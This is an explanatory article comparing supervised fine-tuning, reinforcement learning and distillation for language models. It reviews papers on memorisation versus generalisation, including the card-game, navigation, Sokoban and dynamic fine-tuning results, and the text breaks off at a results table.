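# Does supervised fine-tuning memorise rather than generalise, and does that limit distillation?

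## What SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation do

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, on a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, mainly with two methods, to answer questions, follow instructions or reason through a problem before answering. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability the model gives to example answers from people or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training adjusts it according to the reward they receive. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. It is usually SFT on the teacher's answers.

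In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) concluded from a card game and a street-navigation task that SFT tends to memorise its training data, while RL finds rules that carry over to new variants. If that holds generally, it limits distillation, because a student could reproduce its teacher's answers and still lack whatever allowed the teacher to find them. Whether it holds depends partly on what SFT and RL optimise, and partly on what "memorise" and "generalise" mean, since researchers use both words in several ways.

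### The SFT loss

An SFT example consists of a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer, summed over the answer and averaged over the $N$ examples in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{t}\,-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the reference tokens before position $t$. A reference token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01, so the loss is largest where the reference answer differs most from what the model would have written. Pretraining uses the same loss. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), SFT differs in that developers mask the prompt so that only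 answer tokens count, use smaller batches, and typically set the learning rate one to two orders of magnitude lower.

This formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. A token in the decisive step of a proof counts as much as a token in a stock phrase, and a correct solution worded differently earns no credit. The formula also conditions every prediction on the reference answer up to that point, never on the model's own text. In use, the model has to continue from whatever it has already written, including its mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), lists it with severe overfitting and limited generalisation as a weakness of standard SFT.

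### The policy gradient

RL maximises the expected reward $R$ of answers that the model itself samples, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. For reasoning problems the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A program can check the answer, but it can't differentiate through "correct", so the training uses a policy gradient ("policy" being the RL word for the model that chooses the tokens):

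$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better an answer did than a baseline, such as the average reward. Lambert explains that a positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves the model unchanged.

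Most of the expression is familiar from SFT. If $A$ is always 1 and $y$ comes from a fixed dataset, following this gradient is the same as reducing the SFT loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, writes SFT and several RL algorithms in one such form, with the source of the data and the coefficient on the gradient as the parts that vary. That leaves two differences between SFT and RL as developers usually practise them. SFT trains on text that someone else produced, while RL trains on the model's own. And RL pushes wrong answers down, while SFT only pushes its reference answers up. (Probabilities sum to one, so raising a reference token does lower its rivals. But it lowers good and bad rivals alike, since nothing identifies either.)

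One of these can change without the other. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model on the rest. The online version keeps sampling new answers from the model as it changes.

| Method | Source of the training text | Treatment of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a fixed dataset | People or another model | No check; any in the dataset become more probable |
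| Rejection sampling, then SFT | The model before this round of training | Discarded |
| Online rejection sampling | The model as it currently stands | Discarded |
| RL with a policy gradient | The model as it currently stands | Pushed down |

*DeepSeekMath* compared the two kinds of rejection sampling on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They scored similarly early in training, but the online version later did clearly better on both benchmarks. Neither version penalised any answer, so the source of the text made a difference by itself, at least in that small comparison.

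### GRPO

Much of the research on reasoning models uses one RL algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question the model samples a group of rollouts, that is, complete answers. The algorithm scores each one against its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token of rollout $i$ receives the advantage $A_i$. Take eight rollouts and the right-or-wrong reward that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points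 out, the question contributes no gradient at all, apart from a KL penalty that holds the model near a reference copy of itself. The group average does the job for which the older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a second network of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how far a single batch can move the model.

GRPO can therefore reinforce only what the model already produces at least occasionally. If the model never solves a question, a right-or-wrong reward gives it nothing to learn from. SFT can train the model on answers it would almost never have written, which is much of the appeal of having a teacher.

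### Two forms of distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name, and their version did not involve written answers. They worked with classifiers, which give a probability to each possible label, and they trained the small network to match the whole set of probabilities from the large one. Their argument was that a teacher's wrong answers carry information. A picture of a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, yet that mistake is many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the teacher generalises. To make such tiny probabilities count, they softened them with a temperature $T$, computing each from the network's raw scores $z$ as

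$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

so that a higher $T$ spreads the probability more evenly over the labels.

On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network (the student) was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the student's training images, and it still misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors came from a single badly set parameter, the student's overall bias against answering "3". With that corrected, the student got 98.6 per cent of the threes right without having trained on one, though the researchers chose the correction using the test set, which inflates the figure somewhat. A student can evidently learn some of how its teacher generalises, not just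 the teacher's answers to particular examples.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to models that write text, in their case translations, and arrived at the two forms still in use. In the token-level form the student matches the teacher's probabilities $q$ over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ at each position of a given text $u$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{V}} q(u_j=k \mid x,u_{<j})\,\log \pi_\theta(u_j=k \mid x,u_{<j})$$

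With a fixed teacher, minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_k q_k\log(q_k/\pi_{\theta,k})$ at each position. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and large when a token has substantial probability under the teacher but almost none under the student.

Sequence-level distillation trains the student to match the teacher's distribution over complete answers. Computing this loss exactly would require summing over every possible text, which is infeasible, so Kim and Rush replaced the distribution with one high-probability output from the teacher, $\hat{u}$. The loss then becomes $-\log \pi_\theta(\hat{u}\mid x)$, which is the SFT loss with the teacher's answer as the reference.

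This is a crude approximation. For translation between German and English, the single best output accounted for about 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability on average. Even so, students trained on the teacher's translations did better on English to German than students that matched its token probabilities on the original human translations, and about as well on Thai to English. Training on written answers discards the near misses that interested Hinton and colleagues, because each position has exactly one right token, but sampling several answers to each prompt recovers part of the distribution.

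Most developers have little choice between token-level matching and training on the teacher's text, because many of the strongest teachers are available only through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns text. Token-level matching needs the teacher's probabilities over the vocabulary at every position, which in practice means having its weights. Training on the text works even when the teacher is what Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) calls a black box. The same article puts the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models in this group, since DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama students on reasoning that its R1 model had written out. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the course that accompanies his book, adds that token-level matching requires the teacher and student to cut text into the same tokens. Models in one laboratory's family usually do, but models from different companies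 seldom do. Training on text from closed models has also become more limited, because their APIs stopped returning the full chain of thought, the written reasoning before the final answer, and distillers turned more often to open models as teachers.

When people speak of one company's model "distilling" another's, they nearly always mean SFT, so any general weakness of SFT also applies to that kind of distillation. Such a weakness applies less directly to on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the answer and the teacher scores each token.

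### What a model can generalise to, and what it can memorise

In the card game that Chu and colleagues used, the model receives four playing cards and has to use each card's value exactly once in an expression that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10, so a queen, an 8, a 4 and a 2 can be solved with 10 + 8 + 4 + 2. For the test, the researchers changed the values of the jack, queen and king to 11, 12 and 13 and stated the new rule in the prompt. The same sum now comes to 26, so the model needs a different expression, such as 12 × (8 − 4) ÷ 2.

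"Generalisation" can mean several things, including handling a changed rule. The table applies five of these meanings to the same game. The last three rows are illustrations, not tests from the paper.

| Kind of generalisation | Example for a model trained on the card game |
|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | A hand absent from the training data, with the queen still worth 10 |
| Changed rules or instructions | The queen is worth 12, and the prompt says so |
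| Harder problems | Five cards instead of four |
| Transfer to other subjects | Algebra problems, or writing code |
| Retention of old abilities | Summarising an article as well as before the training |

A good result on one row implies little about the others. Papers also differ over which rows they call out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning different from the training examples. *DeepSeekMath* trained with RL on questions related to two English mathematics benchmarks and classed its other benchmarks as out-of-domain, although those were also mathematics tests, some of them in Chinese. That is a much smaller change than a new rule for the face cards, and a gain there would be weak evidence of whether the model can follow such a rule. Retention is also separate, since a model could master the game under any rule and still get worse at everything else.

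"Memorisation" also has two senses. In the strict sense, a model memorises when it reproduces its training examples word for word, or nearly so. A model that had done only this would fail on new hands even under the old rule, because it would have stored answers only for the training hands. In the looser sense, a model memorises when it learns a shortcut that works only on the training distribution, here "a face card is worth 10". Such a model can solve new hands as long as the rule stays the same, and the expressions it writes for them are not copied from its training data. It can look perfect on the first row of the table and still fail the second completely, because it writes 10 for the queen whatever the prompt says.

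Chu and colleagues define memorisation strictly, as the capacity to generate near-exact copies of training examples, but their changed-rule test detects the shortcut. The difference matters for distillation because the two faults call for different remedies. A student that stores answers is of little use on any new question, whereas a student with a shortcut may be very useful until the task changes. Varying the face-card rule in the training set might have prevented the shortcut. A model could also fail the test without having learned the shortcut, if it interpreted the new rule correctly but made arithmetic mistakes with 11, 12 and 13.

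When every training prompt states the same rule, neither SFT nor RL favours a model that applies the rule over one that ignores it. If the queen is worth 10 in every training hand, both models can reach the same loss under SFT and earn the same reward for a correct answer under RL. So if RL produces models that cope better with the new rule, the reason has to lie in how training moves the model from its starting point.

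## The case that SFT memorises and RL generalises

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chu and colleagues put Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, through a first round of SFT. They then continued from that single checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute, so any difference at the end has to come from the second stage. They make the strong claim that SFT memorises because of how it works, whatever the quality of its examples. If so, a distiller couldn't escape the problem by collecting better answers from the teacher.

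### The card game and the city streets

In the RL stage, a program called a verifier checks each answer. The model then gets its earlier attempts and the verifier's feedback and tries again, up to five times for each hand of cards. A correct equation scores 5 points, a legal equation with the wrong total scores −1, and an equation with numbers that aren't on the cards scores −2. The SFT stage uses one expert answer for each prompt, with no retries.

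In the second task, V-IRL, the model navigated the streets of real cities by following written directions such as "Turn right to face north". At each point it went forward, turned or stopped. The training prompt required the model to name every turn by compass direction, but in the test it had to use relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right". Each task had a text version and a version with images, and the table gives the scores under the changed rules in per cent.

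| Task under the changed rule | Shared checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The card scores count hands solved within the permitted attempts, and the navigation scores count single correct steps. RL improved all four results, while SFT worsened them. Text navigation is the most striking case, because the shared checkpoint already took four in five steps correctly under the new rule, and further SFT destroyed that ability.

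RL's gains are much smaller than SFT's losses. After RL, the model still failed 85 per cent of the text hands. Step accuracy also overstates success, since finishing a route requires every step to be right. On the image version, neither method finished more than 1 per cent of routes under the new rule.

Comparing SFT and RL at equal computation also calls for some caution. RL uses much of its computation to generate answers. The researchers estimate that each training token in the card game takes about three times as much computation under RL as under SFT, so the SFT runs trained on roughly three times as many tokens. This is a fair comparison for a developer with a fixed amount of computation, but it also gives SFT more opportunity to overfit.

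The visual tests kept the rules the same and changed what the model saw. In the card game, the model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones. RL raised its score from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent, while SFT lowered it to 13.7 per cent. In the navigation task, the model trained on New York streets and was tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. RL raised the number of routes it completed from 3 (16.7 per cent) to 14 (77.8 per cent), while SFT lowered it to 2 (11.1 per cent). The best earlier system had scored 44 per cent. The navigation result is the paper's strongest for RL, but it rests on only 18 routes.

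RL also made the model better at reading the cards in a picture, while SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues suggest that SFT overfits to the reasoning tokens and neglects the smaller number of tokens that name the cards. However, the RL reward directly encouraged accurate reading by subtracting 1.5 points whenever the model misread the cards.

RL generalised much better when the model was allowed more attempts. The researchers trained with RL on the text card game while allowing 1, 3, 5 or 10 attempts, again with equal compute, and the score under the changed rule rose by 0.48, 2.15, 2.99 and 5.99 points respectively. With a single attempt, RL barely generalised. The benefit may have come from practising with feedback, which the SFT model had never done. To check this, they ran SFT on sequences that included mistakes and verifier messages, and the model still got worse under the new rule.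 They concluded that the problem was SFT itself rather than its data. That conclusion is too strong, because the extra sequences varied the attempts but not the value of the face cards, which is what the test changed.

RL failed in two situations. When the researchers skipped the first round of SFT, every RL run on the text card game failed. The base model answered with long, unstructured text (in one case a Python program to search for the solution), and the verifier could not find an answer to reward. The researchers note that DeepSeek had succeeded with RL straight from a base model, and they attribute the difference to the base model. RL also couldn't rescue a checkpoint that had had far too much SFT and started with under 1 per cent step accuracy on the changed navigation rule. So the comparison is between a moderate amount of SFT followed by RL, and a great deal of SFT.

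### Whether the model copied its training examples

Chu and colleagues didn't measure how closely the model's outputs matched its training examples, which their strict definition of memorisation would require. High accuracy under the rule used in training could come from either recall or arithmetic, because there are only 1,820 combinations of four cards, ignoring suit and order, and a long training run may well include most of them.

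The navigation test has a similar problem, because its routes came from the same database of 1,000 New York routes as the training data. In one failure shown in the paper, the prompt allows only relative directions and the instruction is "Turn right to face northwest", but the model answers "northwest" instead of "right". The model could have stored the old answer for that corner, or it could have learned to pick out the compass word from any instruction. Either would produce this error.

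The simpler reading is that the model learned a shortcut. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduced the collapse and traced it to prompts that never varied, which would make the collapse a fault of the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) offers more relevant evidence on copying. It tested models on new combinations of familiar parts and found that RL, unlike SFT, avoided copying combinations that were frequent in training. Even there, SFT copied patterns rather than whole examples, so "SFT memorises" is best read in the looser sense.

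### Problems harder than the training examples

A changed rule is an unusual demand, and a distiller may care more about whether a student can go beyond the difficulty of its examples. Here the case for RL is stronger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers (and the reverse), then tested it on three-digit numbers times numbers of three to nine digits. The SFT examples included reflection, meaning that they showed a solver checking its work and trying again. These are the percentages correct, on 100 problems for each size:

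| Digits | Original model | SFT with reflection | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 74 | 96 | 98 |
| 3 × 5 | 5 | 94 | 92 |
| 3 × 6 | 1 | 49 | 90 |
| 3 × 7 | 4 | 4 | 72 |
| 3 × 9 | 1 | 0 | 34 |

Up to five digits the two methods are equal, so anyone testing only at that level would have seen no difference. To find out where it came from, Zhao and colleagues split the model's behaviour into making an attempt and deciding whether to keep it. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt is right, $c$ the chance that the model accepts a right answer, and $w$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one and tries again. The chance of ending on a right answer is then

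$$\frac{s\,c}{1-s(1-c)-(1-s)\,w}$$

Suppose a model gets one attempt in five right, accepts every right answer, and tries again whenever it rejects an answer. If it rejects half of its wrong answers, its final accuracy is 33 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if it rejects none. The RL model behaved much like the first case: on the largest problems, under 20 per cent of its first attempts were correct, but it still rejected 40 to 60 per cent of its errors. The SFT model's rejection rate fell almost to zero. It had learned to write "let me recompute" without then changing its answer. Its first attempts also deteriorated faster, so the lack of checking explains only part of the gap.

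Zhao and colleagues' explanation for this is less convincing than their measurements. They argue that SFT gives most of its training signal to the many calculation tokens and very little to the few that determine whether the model retries, whereas a reward for the whole attempt affects both equally. But a policy gradient also sums over all tokens, and calculation tokens outnumber retry tokens in that sum too.

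RL also generalises better than SFT in agents and robots. *MEM1* (2025) trained one agent with RL on tasks that combine two questions, and another with SFT on tasks with one, two or three questions. On two-question tasks, the RL agent averaged 0.71 exactly correct answers per task and the SFT agent 0.43. The averages were 1.63 and 0.09 on six-question tasks, and 1.90 and zero on sixteen-question tasks. In robot control, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison in which RL succeeded on about 75 per cent of OOD tasks and SFT on about 55. The new SFT run did noticeably better than the original, which suggests that the earlier comparison understated SFT's performance, but it was still clearly worse than RL.

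RL also has limits on this kind of test. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that learned to write simulation programs through RL could combine skills they had learned separately. They could also handle altered versions of their tasks, though the gains shrank as difficulty rose. Their scores stayed near zero on tasks that needed a qualitatively different solution.

### From mathematics to everything else

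All of these tasks are narrow. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked what happens to the rest of a model's abilities when developers train it on mathematics, as they do for most reasoning models. They ran more than 20 published models on twelve benchmarks: four in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning, and four "non-reasoning" ones, such as following instructions. For each group $g$ they computed a transferability index,

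$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

where $\Delta R$ is the average gain over the model's own starting point, as a proportion of the starting score. An index of 50 means that the group improved half as much as mathematics did, and a negative index means that it got worse.

On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index, from −3.1 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to −166.3 for S1.1-7B. Five of the six RL models had a positive index. The sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, about the same as the best 32-billion-parameter SFT model.

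This audit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups started from different places. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruct models, which had already learned to follow instructions and so could lose that ability. Every RL model began as a base model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7, while the RL model SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The index therefore shows a large loss for OpenThinker2-7B and a small gain for SimpleRL-7B, even though their final scores differ by less than a point.

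Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison that removes that difference. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base separately with RL and SFT on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer and no KL penalty. For SFT, they distilled from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using rejection sampling to keep only its correct solutions. They trained one student on solutions generated in "thinking" mode, with a long chain of thought, and another on solutions generated with that mode off.

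| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (school competition maths) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
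| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The student trained on thinking answers nearly matched RL on three of the four mathematics tests, so distillation did transfer the intended skill. But its programming score fell by 8 points, and all four of its non-reasoning scores dropped, two of them almost to zero. RL improved every score in the table, including an 11-point gain in programming.

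The individual scores are a better guide than the index. Recalculating the index for other reasoning from those scores gives about 86 for the thinking student and 84 for RL, whereas Huan and colleagues print 68.6 and 79.6. (Their printed RL average for the same four tests should also be about 51, not 60.0.) Nearly all of both recalculated values comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored so low that any competent result counts as a very large relative gain. Without ACPBench, the index is about zero for the thinking student and 15 for RL, a modest advantage for RL.

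The near-zero scores may also come partly from models reasoning at length where the test expects a short reply. Qwen3-14B, the Qwen team's finished model built on the same base, scores 2.6 on CoQA and 5.5 on HaluEval in thinking mode. With thinking switched off, the same weights score 44.1 and 70.7. Huan and colleagues give an example in which the thinking student, asked for a resignation email, produced thousands of tokens of repetitive deliberation about the request. Long reasoning can't fully explain the low scores, though, because the student that learned from answers without thinking did almost as badly on HaluEval and slightly worse on IFEval.

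To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers compared hidden states (the numbers a network computes between input and output) before and after training. They reduced these states to two dimensions and measured how far the average had moved. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 units under RL and 19.2 for the thinking student. On the non-reasoning tests, it moved 36.9 and 38.2 units respectively. Those last two distances are almost equal, although one model had improved on those tests and the other had collapsed, so this measure doesn't explain the losses.

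The methods differ more clearly in how they change word choice. The researchers checked how highly the original model would have ranked each token in each trained model's text. The average rank moved by 0.98 places for RL and by 10.6 for the student without thinking. In one algebra problem, 15 tokens changed rank under RL, mostly words for setting up and solving the equations. Under SFT, 390 tokens changed rank, including many instances of "wait" and "alternatively", though the SFT answer was also much longer. RL may change word choice less because it trains on the model's own text, in which case the loss function may not be responsible.

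*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) went further by intervening on models' internal features. SFT quickly added highly specialised features, which then stopped changing, while RL made smaller changes that continued through training and largely preserved the base model's features. Switching off a small set of features made the RL model worse, and amplifying the same features in the base model improved its performance on tasks it hadn't trained on. These interventions link particular features to generalisation much more directly than a distance between averages can.

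### The argument from the gradient

If SFT causes these failures by its nature, the cause should be visible in its mathematics. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that it is. They begin with the SFT gradient for one prompt $x$ and its reference answer $y^*$, and write it as a sum over every possible answer $y$ in which only $y^*$ counts. They then multiply and divide by the model's probability for $y$:

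$$-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

A sum weighted by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is an average over answers that the model samples itself, so the right-hand side equals

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

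The SFT gradient has the form of a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the model reproduces the reference exactly and 0 otherwise, and it is multiplied by $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the reference. At the token level, a reference token with probability 0.01 gets weight 100, and one with probability 0.5 gets weight 2. Wu and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly pushes up the probability of unlikely tokens, and that this makes training unstable and leads to overfitting.

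Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability of that token, so that the $1/p$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \operatorname{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ ("stop gradient") means that training treats the factor as a constant. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so multiplying by the factor leaves just the gradient of $p$. This one-line code change means that DFT maximises the reference token's probability, while SFT maximises its logarithm.

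DFT produced much larger gains than plain SFT. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. SFT raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9 to 18.0, while DFT raised it to 31.6. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 21.3 to 23.6 with SFT and to 37.2 with DFT. SFT sometimes lowered scores on the hardest tests. The larger model's AIME 2024 score fell from 6.7 to 2.5 with SFT but rose to 8.6 with DFT. In programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on the HumanEval benchmark fell from 62.2 to 54.9 with SFT and rose to 67.7 with DFT. Gains were smaller on tests that combine images with mathematics. DFT outperformed SFT at all four learning rates they tried, so a badly chosen rate for SFT is unlikely to explain the difference.

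The explanation in terms of $1/p$ rests on a correct equation, but the equation only rewrites the SFT gradient without changing it. The model would sample a token of probability 0.01 only once in a hundred attempts, so a weight of 100 on that one attempt averages out to 1. The effect of SFT on a token is easier to see in its logit, the raw score from which the model computes the probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the reference token's logit as $p-1$, which never exceeds 1 in size. DFT multiplies this gradient by $p$.

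| Probability of the reference token | Weight $1/p$ | Upward push on its logit, SFT | Upward push on its logit, DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes the least likely token in the table about twice as hard as the even-odds token, not fifty times as hard. DFT pushes it about one twenty-fifth as hard as the even-odds token. DFT therefore does more than remove a distortion. It rests on the assumption that a reference token to which the model gives a very low probability is probably noise or one of several equally good wordings. That assumption is sensible for much of a worked solution, and the tokens DFT left least likely were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas.

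DFT's down-weighting of unlikely tokens does harm when those are the tokens the model needs to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2 to 36.6 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.1. Wu and colleagues say that DFT suits tasks on which the model is already fairly competent, and may work poorly on hard or under-represented examples. This seriously limits its use in distillation, because much of what a teacher can offer is in tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

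Other results also make it hard to blame the loss alone. The derivation concerns the probability of a complete answer, but when Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers, the model scored 15.8, no better than before training. Only the token-by-token version worked well. Plain SFT also brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 29.2, against 18.0 with the original data, when they trained it for three passes on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Better data and longer training together improved SFT nearly as much as the new loss had. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) similarly criticises Wu's team for using answers of uneven quality and Chu's for training only briefly. The loss does matter, though, since DFT still added 9 points on the better data.

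The mathematics tests in that paper all use new problems of a familiar kind, so they don't show whether DFT would stop a model from writing "northwest" when the prompt asks for "right".

Similar gains are possible without changing the loss. Li and colleagues ran ordinary SFT, froze the change it had made to the model, and then trained small controls that strengthen, weaken or reverse that change at each token. On mathematics, their three models beat DFT by 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points. Ordinary SFT had evidently taught the models something useful, but they applied it too indiscriminately. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) kept the loss unchanged and removed the hard examples before training, which also improved OOD results in models that handle images and text.

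The theory has also become more qualified. According to *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), DFT provably optimises a closer approximation to the RL objective than SFT does, unless the model gives every example the same probability, but it also makes the model drift steadily from its reference distribution. In a simplified mathematical setting, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that RL generalises to any new mixture of solution methods, and that SFT does too, with an error that shrinks at the same rate, if each method the test requires was common enough in the training data.

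## The case that data and training conditions cause the failure

The collapse in the card game may come from training prompts that never changed the rule, rather than from SFT itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back.

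### Models that kept to the old instructions

For Sokoban, the training data came from a search program that solved small puzzles (a six-by-six grid with one box). This gave 3,981 positions, each paired with a good move. The training prompt always used the names up, down, left and right for the moves. The test prompts replaced these with 1 to 4, A to D, or an arbitrary set of symbols, while the puzzles stayed the same. For the card game, the researchers trained models on 10,000 of Chu and colleagues' training examples, in which every face card was worth 10, and tested them with the face cards worth 5 or 7.

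Both models solved more than 90 per cent of the puzzles when the moves had their original names, but the collapse recurred when the moves had new names. Their success rate on the renamed puzzles usually rose briefly at the start of training and then fell to almost zero.

A score of zero could mean that a model had lost the skill, or that it had the skill but was ignoring the prompt. To tell these apart, the researchers also counted valid answers. A Sokoban answer is valid if it uses one of the permitted names, however bad the move. A card answer is valid if it gives the face cards their new value and forms a legal equation. Validity was high early in SFT and then dropped quickly, so the models could follow the new instructions at first but lost that ability through training.

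The most telling test was a "fake environment", in which the prompt gives the new names for the moves but the scoring program accepts only the old ones. A model that follows the prompt scores zero. Qwen scored 93 per cent and Llama 90 per cent, close to their results on ordinary puzzles (98 and 92). In the card game, Llama scored 68 per cent in the fake environment and 71 per cent in the ordinary one. The models could still solve the problems, but they answered in the terms they had learned in training. They had learned a shortcut rather than memorised answers, and this test shows that much more directly than Chu and colleagues' did.

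The frozen prompt explains three of the four cases, but not Qwen on the card game. Qwen scored 1 per cent in the fake version, so it was not applying the old rule. Yet it solved only about a quarter of the hands when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, compared with 61 per cent under the training rule.

### Varied prompts and written reasoning

If the fixed prompt creates the shortcut, varying it should remove the shortcut. For each Sokoban example, the researchers drew four random words and stated in the prompt which word meant which move. For the card game, they trained under several rules, such as all face cards worth 8, or the jack worth 7, the queen 8 and the king 9. As a second remedy, they replaced the bare answers with answers that included a chain of thought. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent:

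| Test | Bare answers | Varied prompts | Chain of thought | Both | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban as in training | 98 | 91 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Moves named by numbers | 0 | 89 | 80 | 98 | 69 |
| Moves named by random symbols | 0 | 84 | 22 | 100 | 55 |
| Larger grid, two boxes | 19 | 9 | 28 | 40 | 10 |
| Cards as in training | 61 | 78 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
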